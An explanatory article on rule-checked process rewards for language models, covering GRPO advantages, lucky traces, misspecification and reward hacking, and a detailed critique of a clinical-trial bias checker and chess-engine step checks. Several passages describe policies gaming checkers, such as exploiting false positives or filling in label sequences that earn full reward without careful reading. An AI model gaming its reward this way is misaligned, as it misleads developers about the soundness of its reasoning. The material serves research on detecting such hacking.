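# Rule-checked process rewards for language models: how they work and how they are gamed or misspecified

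## Rewarding reasoning steps and not only answers

A process reward scores the intermediate steps of a language model's written reasoning rather than only its final answer. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In most research on process rewards, the scorer is a neural network. But some domains have written rules for what counts as a valid step, such as a clinical guideline, the rules of chess, a logic calculus, or a policy on who may open which file. In these domains, an ordinary program can check each step against the rules, and its verdicts can serve as the reward. The verdicts are exact and repeatable, but the coded rules may differ from the ones the designers had in mind, and training adjusts the model to satisfy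 the coded rules.

### How a reward changes a language model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it sets the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the prompt and the text so far. The trace is the reasoning that the policy writes before its final answer. Training repeatedly samples traces, scores them, and adjusts the policy to make the high-scoring traces more probable.

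A widely used algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor needed a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the standard of comparison. The advantage of response i is

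Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Four responses are enough to show the arithmetic, but real groups are larger. DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per question.

| Four rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
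| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in this case. The group then contributes nothing to learning from the reward. With rewards of only 0 and 1, this happens exactly when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

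The second and third rows have identical advantages, although the rewards in the third differ by only a tenth, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a related side effect, which is that questions the policy nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, produce larger advantages. Some variants, including the one in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), skip the division, which would give one answer in the second row an advantage of +0.75 and the other three −0.25. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards may differ only by a small amount in the step score. GRPO turns that small difference into advantages as large as a big difference would produce, whether or not it reflects better reasoning.

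Two further terms in the GRPO objective limit each update without changing which responses receive higher rewards. One caps how much the objective can gain from changing a response's probability, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

### A right answer from wrong steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a problem says that three crates hold 12 bottles each and 6 bottles break, and asks how many are left. A sound trace computes 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 6 = 30. Another trace computes 3 × 12 = 35 and 35 − 5 = 30. Its product is wrong and the 5 it subtracts appears nowhere in the problem, but the two errors cancel. An outcome reward gives both traces 1. A process reward, here the fraction of steps that a careful reader would accept, gives the first trace 1 and the second 0.

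Put these into a group of four: two sound traces, the lucky one, and one that computes 36 correctly but then slips and answers 29. The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the lucky trace has an advantage of +0.58 and training makes it more likely. The process rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, and the lucky trace's advantage falls to −1.51. (The trace with the wrong answer now fares better than the lucky one, at −0.30, which may or may not be what the designers want.)

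In its outcome version, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so a wrong step in a rewarded response is reinforced as strongly as a correct one. DeepSeekMath also describes a process version, which normalises all the step scores in the group together and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after that token.

Lucky traces occur in practice. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one from a model trained on final answers alone. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and gets the correct answer, 12.

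### Where step scores come from

The most direct way to score reasoning steps is to have people read a trace and mark each step. Nobody can do this for the millions of traces in a training run, so developers collect a limited set of labels and train a network to predict them. Anything that scores steps is usually called a process reward model (PRM), but in most of the literature the term means this kind of trained network.

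Human labels are expensive, and much later work replaces them with labels that a computer can generate. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces this line of work. The best-known method, Math-Shepherd, stops a solution after a given step, samples many continuations from there, and rates the step by how many reach the correct answer. Unlike a human label, this rating estimates the chance of eventual success, so an incorrect step can earn a good rating if the model tends to recover from it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates labels for a step's value from labels for its correctness.

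A general-purpose language model can also be prompted to judge each step. This requires no training data for the scorer, but the score is still a neural network's estimate. Both trained and prompted scorers are neural step scorers.

The remaining source is a rule checker, a deterministic program that applies explicit domain rules to the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the two families by describing a program's result as "checked rather than predicted". The clearest example is formal mathematics, where the compiler for the programming language Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* reports that rewarding individual proof steps beat outcome-only training in most of its settings. Outside mathematics, *Beyond Outcome Verification*, by Pronesti, Belz and Hou, applies rule checks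 to assessments of clinical trials.

A rule checker needs steps that a program can read. The usual solution, described in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), is to first fine-tune the model on synthetic traces in a fixed format, so that a program can extract each claim and compare it with known facts. The checker tests only what its programmers coded. A program that only recomputes equations would reject "3 × 12 = 35" in the crate example but accept "35 − 5 = 30", a wrong step in that problem even though the arithmetic is correct.

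### From human step labels to answer checking, and back

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured the share of final answers that were wrong and, separately, the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contained at least one mistake according to human annotators. Their main result was a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%.

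The 14.0% and 3.4% figures are hard to compare because the models differ in several ways. The 14.0% comes from an earlier, larger model that was prompted, not fine-tuned. The model that scored 3.4% was first trained to imitate human worked solutions, which is a form of process feedback, and then trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model trained only on final-answer labels. Using human step labels instead gave 3.8%, but with 200 problems per model and annotators who often disagreed, the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% means little. Comparisons within the experiment are more informative. Imitating worked solutions and training on final answers alone produced similar rates of wrong answers (22.3% and 23.5%), but imitation produced fewer trace errors (11.4% versus 19.8%).

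The network trained on final-answer labels succeeded because its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, even though they agreed with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a correct result.

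In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI extended the comparison to harder problems and far more labels. They released PRM800K, about 800,000 human judgements that mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To compare the two kinds of label, they had a fixed model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and a scorer pick one. The scorer trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the scorer trained on final-answer labels and 69.6% for a majority vote among the answers. Because the two scorers had different training sets, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical data, and step labels again gave better results. They did not use the scorers to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result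 therefore supports using step scores to choose among finished solutions, but does not show what happens when a policy adapts to the scorer over thousands of updates.

By early 2025 the field had moved away from rewarding reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with GRPO on two rewards that a program could compute, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek's researchers avoided using neural networks to score outcomes or steps because they had seen policies exploit such scorers in large-scale training. The method became known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu,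 Tartaglini et al., 2026) describes it as a standard part of language model post-training.

Researchers returned to step checks over the same two years, largely because they had examined the traces that this recipe produced. *FAPO* (2025) identifies the mechanism from the crate example, in which flawed and sound solutions with the same answer earn the same reward. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) measures the effect on a small model trained on outcomes. The chance that at least one of N attempts has the right answer keeps growing with N, but the chance that at least one has both the right answer and valid reasoning is much lower and levels off near 64 attempts. For models that reason about images, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that outcome training raised answer accuracy but did not change the share of answers that were both correct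 and consistent with the trace.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the trace mattered to the answer. They cut traces short at successive points and measured how much the model's answer changed, and they tested whether a second model could recover the answer from the trace without seeing the question. Their main experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks. Outcome training reduced how much cutting the trace changed the answer on 19 tasks, and it made the answer less recoverable from the trace on 17.

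*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that answer-only rewards can also favour good reasoning, though indirectly. Let p be the share of sampled traces with sound reasoning, α the probability that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the probability that an unsound one does. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected mean reward of the group is pα + (1 − p)β, and sound traces earn on average (1 − p)(α − β) more than that. With p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the margin is 0.3. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common as long as α is larger than β.

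The argument is valid, but the size of the effect depends on the gap between α and β. When a model can guess the answer, or produce it without relying on its trace, the two probabilities are close and the outcome reward has little effect on the reasoning. Yu and colleagues seem to have observed this. On the tasks where both of their measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly, with no trace, improved about as much. Only the tasks whose accuracy rose by more than 50 points showed reliable gains on both measures.

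Step checks may also provide a denser signal, since some reasoning traces can be better than others even when every answer in a group is wrong. It is less certain that neural step scorers provide this benefit in training. Liu and colleagues find that these scorers have a clear advantage in selecting among solutions but a doubtful one in reinforcement learning, where policies can exploit the scorer's errors. *VeriGate* (2026) also stresses this danger. Rule checkers appeal to researchers because they score steps without a neural network that can be fooled. But they can still be wrong, and rewards can go wrong in two ways that need separate names.

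### Misspecification and reward hacking

The true reward is what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the score that training actually uses. Misspecification is a difference between the two that exists before any training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a proxy that doesn't preserve the true reward's ordering of outputs. The narrower definition suits GRPO, which subtracts the group mean, so a constant error cancels out, such as when a checker gives every trace 0.2 too much.

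Reward hacking happens in a training run when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal account. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ scores higher than π on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. Hackability, like misspecification, is a property of the reward functions, together with the set of policies under consideration. If a pair is hackable, a policy change that raises the proxy reward could lower the true reward, but a given training run may never make that change.

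Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 2). If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is still misspecified in the broad sense, but the pair is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores strictly higher than another on the proxy and strictly lower on the true reward.

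Such harmless omissions are rarer than the example suggests. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies (those that act with some randomness), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Language models are stochastic policies, so by this definition practically any imperfect checker is hackable. The definition is deliberately strict, as they acknowledge, and it ignores how much training takes place and where the policy starts.

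The program that recomputes equations gives full marks to the trace "20 + 10 = 30" on the crate problem, because the equation is true, even though it has nothing to do with crates. This is misspecification, and anyone could discover it by reading the code. Whether it leads to hacking depends on what the policy writes during training. If the policy never writes such a trace, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. If it writes one in a group whose other traces contain arithmetic errors, the irrelevant trace receives a positive advantage, and later groups will tend to contain more like it. Designers can therefore look for misspecification before training by running the checker on traces whose merit they already know. To detect hacking, they have to track both the proxy reward and the true reward during training, because the true reward often rises with the proxy at first and falls only later.

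## How a rule checker scores a trace: judging bias in clinical trials

Reviewers of clinical trials already work through written questions in a fixed order, which makes their work a natural place to try rule-checked rewards. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which gather the trials of a treatment and combine their results. A badly run trial can distort the combined result, so the reviewers also judge each trial's risk of bias, the risk that something in its design, conduct or reporting pushed the result in one direction. They rate each source of bias separately, here as low, moderate or high risk.

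In January 2026, Pronesti and colleagues turned this procedure into a reward for reinforcement learning, a method they call Verifiable Process Reward Models (VPRMs). Readers who know PRMs as neural networks may find the name confusing, because the scorer here is a program that compares words from a fixed vocabulary.

### Named steps and a decision tree

The policy reads the full text of a trial report. Its prompt also gives a comparison (such as stem cells against placebo), an outcome (such as remission) and the definition of one of nine types of bias, lettered A to I. For that type, the prompt lists three or four step names and the labels each step allows. The policy must write the steps in order, reasoning in free text under each name and then giving one label. After the last step, it states a risk level.

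Type A concerns randomisation. In a sound trial, chance determines who gets the treatment. If doctors can foresee the next assignment, they may steer healthier patients into one group, which would make the treatment look better or worse than it is. The policy has to answer four questions.

| Step name | Question | Allowed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Identify_randomization_report | Does the report explain how the trial assigned patients? | reported, not_reported |
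| Classify_randomization_method | Was the method truly random? | random, non_random |
| Assess_sequence_predictability | Could anyone foresee the next assignment? | unpredictable, predictable |
| Baseline_imbalance | Did the groups probably differ at the start? | likely, none |

A decision tree turns the four labels into a risk level. The code runs through these tests in order and stops at the first one that applies:

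1. If the report does not explain the randomisation, the risk is moderate.
2. If the method was not random, the risk is high.
3. If the sequence was predictable, the risk is moderate.
4. If a baseline imbalance is likely, the risk is high.
5. Otherwise the risk is low.

The four steps allow 16 combinations of labels, of which ten lead to moderate risk, five to high and one to low. The order of the tests matters. A likely imbalance makes the risk high if the sequence was unpredictable, but if the sequence was predictable, the code returns moderate without checking for an imbalance. Pronesti and colleagues present their trees as the rules of RoB 2, Cochrane's assessment tool, but this does not establish that the code agrees with the official guidance.

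### How the labels become a reward

Each training example has a reference trace. It consists of the right step names in order, a reference label for each step, which a larger language model wrote in advance, and the risk level that the human reviewers assigned. Step t of the policy's trace earns

rₜ = wₜⁿ × (score for the step name) + wₜˡ × (score for the label).

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the designers fix the weights before training. With a fixed vocabulary, the natural choice is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The whole trace earns

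R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + r_label,

where T is the number of steps and r_label scores the final risk level.

As written, the formula compares each item with its reference separately and does not include the decision tree. The checker never runs the policy's own labels through the tree to see whether they lead to the risk level the policy states, so the tree influences training only as far as the reference labels agree with it.

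The preprint does not state the weights, so the ones in this example are invented: 0.125 for each right name, 0.125 for each right label and 1 for the right risk level. A perfect four-step trace then earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. The dataset includes a trial of stem cell transplantation for Crohn's disease whose investigators used a computer-generated random sequence. Its reference labels are reported, random, unpredictable and none, which the tree maps to low. Suppose that the policy writes four traces about this trial, all with the right step names:

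- The sound trace gives the four reference labels and answers low.
- The slipped trace gives the four reference labels but answers high.
- The lucky trace labels the sequence predictable and an imbalance likely, both wrong, and still answers low.
- The failed trace gets all four labels wrong and answers moderate.

| Trace | Names | Labels | Risk level | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with outcome reward only |
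|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | +1.15 | +1 |
| Slipped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.52 | −1 |
| Lucky | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | +0.73 | +1 |
| Failed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.36 | −1 |

The step scores distinguish traces that get the same outcome reward. The sound trace now scores higher than the lucky one, and the slipped trace scores higher than the failed one. But the lucky trace still has a positive advantage, so this update makes it more likely even though half of its labels are wrong.

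Changing the weights would not easily fix this. Every trace in the group has the right names, so the name scores cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean. The lucky trace's advantage turns negative only if a label is worth more than 1, the value of the risk level. But once a label is worth more than 1/3, the slipped trace's advantage becomes positive, and training reinforces a trace that ends in the wrong answer.

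The reward also loses information about where a trace went wrong, because VPRM training adds the step scores into one number. In the lucky trace, the wrong label "predictable" is therefore reinforced as strongly (+0.73) as the correct label "random". Only comparisons between traces can correct this. If two traces differ in just one label, the one with the reference label gets a reward 0.125 higher, so over many groups the reference labels should become more likely. DeepSeekMath's process version of GRPO would use the step scores more directly.

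The reward may include another term, because the preprint's plot of training rewards shows a "thought format" reward that is missing from the formula. The same group used such a term in an earlier system. In *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning*, Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to extract numbers from trial reports, giving a weight of 0.8 to correct values, 0.1 to a valid output format and 0.1 to the format of the reasoning. In the VPRM plot, the format reward levels off early. Once every trace in a group earns it, it cancels out, as the name scores do.

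### A theorem about average rewards

Pronesti and colleagues support their method with a theorem. Take a single prompt, and call a trace correct if it satisfies the rules of the task. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a correct trace, μ_c the average reward of correct traces, μ_i the average reward of incorrect ones, and σ the standard deviation of the reward. The average reward over all traces is then m = pμ_c + (1 − p)μ_i. The theorem makes three assumptions:

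- The reward has a finite variance that is not zero.
- The group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to come close to m and σ.
- Correct traces earn more on average than incorrect ones, so μ_c > μ_i.

The conclusion is that correct traces have a positive average advantage and incorrect traces a negative one. The proof substitutes the definition of m into the formula for the advantage:

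average advantage of correct traces = (μ_c − m)/σ = (1 − p)(μ_c − μ_i)/σ > 0

average advantage of incorrect traces = (μ_i − m)/σ = −p(μ_c − μ_i)/σ < 0

The four traces about the Crohn's disease trial follow these formulas. Only the sound trace is correct, so p = 0.25 and μ_c = 2. The other three have an average reward of 1.083, and σ is 0.596. The formulas give an advantage of +1.15 for the sound trace and an average of −0.38 for the others, which matches the mean of their individual advantages (−0.52, +0.73 and −1.36). The lucky trace's positive advantage is therefore compatible with the theorem, since an incorrect trace can gain from an update when the other incorrect traces score low enough to pull the average for all incorrect traces below zero.

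The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so the class of traces with the higher average reward must end up above zero on average, and the other class below it. The significance of this result depends on how "correct" is defined. If a correct trace is one that matches the reference in every item, correct traces get the maximum reward by definition, so the assumption holds automatically and the theorem shows only that training favours agreement with the reference. If a correct trace is one that a careful reviewer would accept, the assumption is a factual claim about the checker, and it can be false if the checker is misspecified.

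Suppose two of the four reference labels for a trial are wrong, while the reference risk level is right. A careful trace gives the true labels and the right level, and scores 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75. A trace that repeats the reference's errors scores 2. In a group with equal numbers of each, the mean is 1.875 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so the careful traces have an advantage of −1 and the others +1. The same two lines of algebra apply with the signs reversed, so training makes careful reading less likely.

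A positive gap between μ_c and μ_i does not show that the step scores are helping, either. In its appendix, the VPRM preprint explains the third assumption by saying that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often. Those words come from the theorem it extends, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, where the reward depends on the answer alone and the gap is α − β. With step scores in the reward, and a right risk level worth 1, the gap becomes

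μ_c − μ_i = (difference in average step scores) + (α − β).

If α − β is 0.6 and the step checker favours unsound traces by 0.25, the total gap is still 0.35. The theorem still applies, even though the step scores have made the gap smaller than it would be with the answer alone. According to the appendix, an outcome reward is the special case of a VPRM with no intermediate labels, so the guarantee covers both kinds of reward and does not show which of them trains a better model.

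When a checker only accepts or rejects responses, μ_c, the average reward of correct responses, is the rate at which the checker accepts them, and μ_i, the average reward of incorrect responses, is its false positive rate. Their difference, μ_c − μ_i, is Youden's index, J. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive an advantage gap of J/σ and show that the sign of J determines whether good or bad responses spread during training. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python programming tasks and deliberately corrupted the rewards. Accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the formula predicts.

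A checker can satisfy the condition overall but fail it on particular prompts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with unit tests that accept too many programs but separate good programs from bad ones on average. As the theory predicts, the faulty programs did not take over, but nearly half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to real bugs, which clustered on tasks identifiable in advance. The equivalent for VPRMs would be a set of trials with the same error in their reference labels. The theorem has to hold for each prompt separately, and a good average across all trials would hide the exceptions.

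### Training results on Qwen2.5-7B

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. CochraneForestExt, a dataset that matches full trial reports with the bias judgements in published Cochrane reviews, supplied 2,651 training examples. Another 774 came from the Cochrane part of RoBBR, a benchmark of bias judgements. The model generated 16 traces per prompt, and training made three passes through the data.

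Pronesti and colleagues tested the trained models on three datasets:

- **CochraneForest** has 1,846 judgements from 48 Cochrane reviews.
- **RoBBR Cochrane** has 906 judgements about 204 papers.
- **RoBBR Non-Cochrane** has 2,489 judgements about 496 papers from reviews published elsewhere.

*Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies* (2025) introduced CochraneForest, which includes only comparisons where at least one trial disagreed with the others. CochraneForestExt omits this condition to provide more data and excludes every trial in CochraneForest, so the policy did not train on the trials in that test set.

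The table gives accuracy followed by macro-F1. F1 combines how often the model is right when it assigns a given risk level with what share of the cases at that level it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the three levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | CochraneForest | RoBBR Cochrane | RoBBR Non-Cochrane |
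|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 / 31.6 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 36.4 / 34.5 |
| Imitation of reference traces | 45.1 / 36.9 | 38.6 / 32.4 | 38.3 / 31.9 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 81.5 / 70.2 | 63.1 / 58.0 | 56.8 / 45.1 |
| GRPO, VPRM reward | 87.9 / 76.7 | 65.2 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 47.2 |
| DAPO, outcome reward only | 76.8 / 57.3 | 60.2 / 45.4 | 55.8 / 43.6 |
| DAPO, VPRM reward | 79.2 / 60.6 | 60.7 / 48.9 | 57.1 / 45.3 |

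Most of the improvement comes from the outcome reward, which, with GRPO, raises accuracy on CochraneForest by 48.6 points over the untrained model. The step scores add another 6.4 points. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which Pronesti and colleagues prompted but did not train, reached 68.4% on the same test.

The step scores improve results in all twelve comparisons in the table, which is decent evidence that they help, but the size of the benefit is less certain. On RoBBR Cochrane, the gain with GRPO is 2.1 points of accuracy, or about 19 judgements, and half a point of F1. A difference that small could easily change in a second run, and the tables give only one figure per configuration, with no spread across repeated runs. The gain on CochraneForest, about 118 judgements, looks more solid, although those judgements are not all independent. CochraneForest contains 330 examples for each of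 the types A to E, so the same trial usually appears several times, and a model that misreads a trial's report may get several questions about it wrong.

DAPO gains less accuracy than GRPO, possibly in part because it discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Step scores could still rank the traces in those groups and would be the only training signal there, so the VPRM runs lost that signal if they kept the filter as the preprint describes it.

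The experimenters ran an ablation, removing parts of the reward to see what the step names and the labels each contribute. All figures are for GRPO on CochraneForest.

| Reward | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step names only | 34.4 | 32.3 |
| Step names and labels | 40.2 | 35.3 |
| Outcome only | 81.5 | 70.2 |
| Outcome and step names | 83.1 | 71.8 |
| Outcome, step names and labels | 87.9 | 76.7 |

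Rewarding the names alone has little effect, with or without the outcome reward. This is expected, since the prompt already lists the names and the policy only has to copy them. Rewarding the labels has a larger effect, adding 4.8 points over rewarding only the outcome and the names.

The accuracy of 40.2% without an outcome reward is harder to interpret. If the policy had learned to give the right labels and then followed the tree, it would have reached the right risk level with little further learning. Either it did not learn the labels well, or it learned them but failed to derive the risk level from them. Running the tree on the policy's labels would distinguish these explanations, but the preprint reports no such test. Pronesti and colleagues avoided the second problem in their numeric-reasoning system, where the model extracted the numbers and ordinary code computed the size of the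 treatment effect and determined what the trial showed.

Pronesti and colleagues also trained the same model with neural step scorers in place of the rule checker. Training with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS as the judge gave 78.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 56.1 on CochraneForest. Training with Med-PRM, a step scorer for medical reasoning, gave 76.8% and 53.4. The preprint says neural scorers improved on outcome-only training, but its table shows both policies doing worse than outcome-only training, which reached 81.5% and 70.2. If the table is right, this strengthens the case for rule checks, though two scorers on one test set are not enough to judge neural scorers in general.

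Pronesti and colleagues emphasise the comparison with outcome rewards. Their abstract, published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, gives the same gain of 6.5 points in F1 as the preprint.

### Do the labels support the answer?

Accuracy measures only whether the final risk level is correct. To examine the traces, Pronesti and colleagues define coherence, the share of traces whose stated risk level matches what the decision tree produces from the trace's own labels. A program runs the policy's labels through the tree to compute coherence, which it does not do for the reward.

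A trace is coherent if its labels lead to its answer, even if none of the labels fit the report. In the Crohn's disease example, the sound trace is coherent. The slipped trace is incoherent because its labels lead to low but its answer is high. The lucky trace is also incoherent because the sequence is labeled predictable, which leads to moderate, but its answer is low. The failed trace begins with "not_reported", which leads to moderate, and its answer is moderate, so it is coherent even though everything in it about the trial is wrong.

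On CochraneForest, the policy trained with GRPO and the VPRM reward was coherent in 89.5% of cases, and the DAPO version in 80.1%. Three larger models that were prompted without additional training were coherent in 36.2% to 50.7%. The table omits the most useful comparison, the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone, so readers can't tell how much of the coherence comes from the step scores and how much from reinforcement learning with this prompt and answer format.

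A second measure, coherent accuracy, counts traces that are both coherent and right. For the GRPO model it is 75.0%. This figure does not fit with the accuracy in the main results. If 75.0% of all traces are coherent and right, and 10.5% are incoherent, then even if every incoherent trace had the right answer, accuracy could be at most

75.0 + (100 − 89.5) = 85.5%.

The main table gives 87.9%. The preprint's formula for coherent accuracy divides by all traces, but its text defines the measure as accuracy among coherent traces only. The text's definition makes the mismatch larger, because the coherent and correct traces would then be 75.0% of 89.5%, or 67.1% of all traces, and accuracy could be at most 77.6%. Under either definition, the two tables cannot describe the same set of outputs. Separate runs or fresh samples from the model might account for the difference, but the preprint does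 not explain it.

The DAPO figures are consistent under the formula. Coherent accuracy is 69.4% and overall accuracy is 79.2%, so the other 9.8 points must come from incoherent traces. If both numbers describe the same outputs, about one right answer in eight followed labels that pointed to a different risk level. The lucky trace in the worked example is of this kind, and the reward formula gives it full marks for the answer.

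### The claim about reward hacking

The preprint argues that rule-based verification "removes the opportunities for reward hacking inherent in neural process rewards". This is true in the narrow sense that there is no scoring network to exploit. The preprint is more careful in its limitations section, where it acknowledges that incomplete guidelines can still cause errors.

Policies can also game deterministic checkers, even though these have no neural scorer to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, found that this can happen when a checker tests a stand-in for what the designers want. One checker of mathematical answers accepted results that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Because such an error is perfectly repeatable, a policy can learn it more easily. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO raises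 the probability of whatever the checker accepts, including its false positives.

None of the VPRM experiments was designed to detect hacking. The closest evidence is the plot of training rewards, in which the process reward and the reward for the right risk level rise together and peak at similar points. Pronesti and colleagues take this as a sign that better steps directly produce better answers, but both rewards are parts of the proxy reward, and a policy that had found a way to raise both would produce the same plot. Accuracy on the test sets is better evidence because it is measured against human reviewers' judgements, which are independent of the step checker. Accuracy rises, which is evidence against any hack that damages the final answers. It does not show whether the labels at each step are true of the trials, and the preprint reports no score for the correctness of individual steps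 on any of the three test sets.

The decision tree for randomisation shows how a policy could score highly without careful reading. Only one of the 16 combinations of labels leads to low risk, so a policy that predicts "low" from a superficial feature of the report, such as a polished methods section, can fill in "reported", "random", "unpredictable" and "none" without checking for any of them. If the prediction is right and the reference labels follow the tree, the trace earns the full reward and counts as coherent. Better predictions would improve both the labels and the answer, so the two reward curves would also rise together. Researchers could test for this behaviour by editing the trial reports, for example by replacing a computer-generated sequence with patients alternating between groups, and checking whether the label for the randomisation method changes.

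## Checkers built on game engines, solvers and formal logic

The VPRM checker relied on an ordered list of questions that Cochrane's reviewers had already written. Most reasoning has no such list. For example, no guideline specifies which moves a chess player should consider or which page a search agent should open next. In 2026, four research groups built step checks for such tasks by comparing steps against a chess engine, a puzzle solver, a logic solver, or the record of what an agent did.

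### Claims about a chess position

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (May 2026), Kyuyoung Kim and colleagues fine-tune a model to analyse chess positions in a fixed, machine-readable format before reinforcement learning begins. They call the whole method verifiable process supervision. For the fine-tuning, they generate 10,000 synthetic traces from a public database of positions that Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine, had already analysed. Each trace lists the engine's three best moves, with what each move captures, whether it gives check or leads to mate, how play might continue, the size of the advantage in pawns, and the chance of winning. The last line gives the best move.

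Reinforcement learning then rewards true claims. The checker computes seven subtask scores, each between 0 and 1, and a missing claim scores 0. The rules of chess settle whether a move captures a piece or gives check. The win rate, the advantage in pawns and the best continuation are the engine's estimates, which Kim and colleagues computed in advance for every training position. If a numerical claim misses the engine's value by d, its score is

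- 1 if d ≤ δ,
- 1 − (d − δ)/(Δ − δ) if δ < d ≤ Δ,
- 0 if d > Δ.

For win rates, δ is 0.1 and Δ is 10 percentage points. If the engine gives a move an 80% chance of winning, a claim of 77% scores 1 − 2.9/9.9 = 0.71 and a claim of 65% scores 0. The seventh subtask, consistency, checks whether the final move is the one with the highest win rate in the trace, and does not involve the engine.

The total reward is

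R = R_form + R_acc + λ(w₁r₁ + … + w₇r₇),

where R_form rewards the output format, R_acc rewards the chosen move and λ is 1. R_acc comes from a small neural network that estimates the chance of winning after that move, so the outcome part of this reward is less rule-like than the step part.

The weights shift towards whatever the policy still does badly. After each update, the training program compares the batch's average score on subtask k, r̄ₖ, with a running average μₖ:

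μₖ ← (1 − α)μₖ + αr̄ₖ

wₖ = exp((1 − μₖ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((1 − μⱼ)/T)

The constant α sets how fast the average moves, and T sets how sharply the weights differ. The program then raises any weight below a minimum to that minimum and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Suppose T = 1 and the policy has mastered one subtask (μ = 1), nearly always fails another (μ = 0.05) and scores 0.5 on the other five. The mastered subtask gets a weight of 0.08, the failing one 0.22 and the rest 0.14 each.

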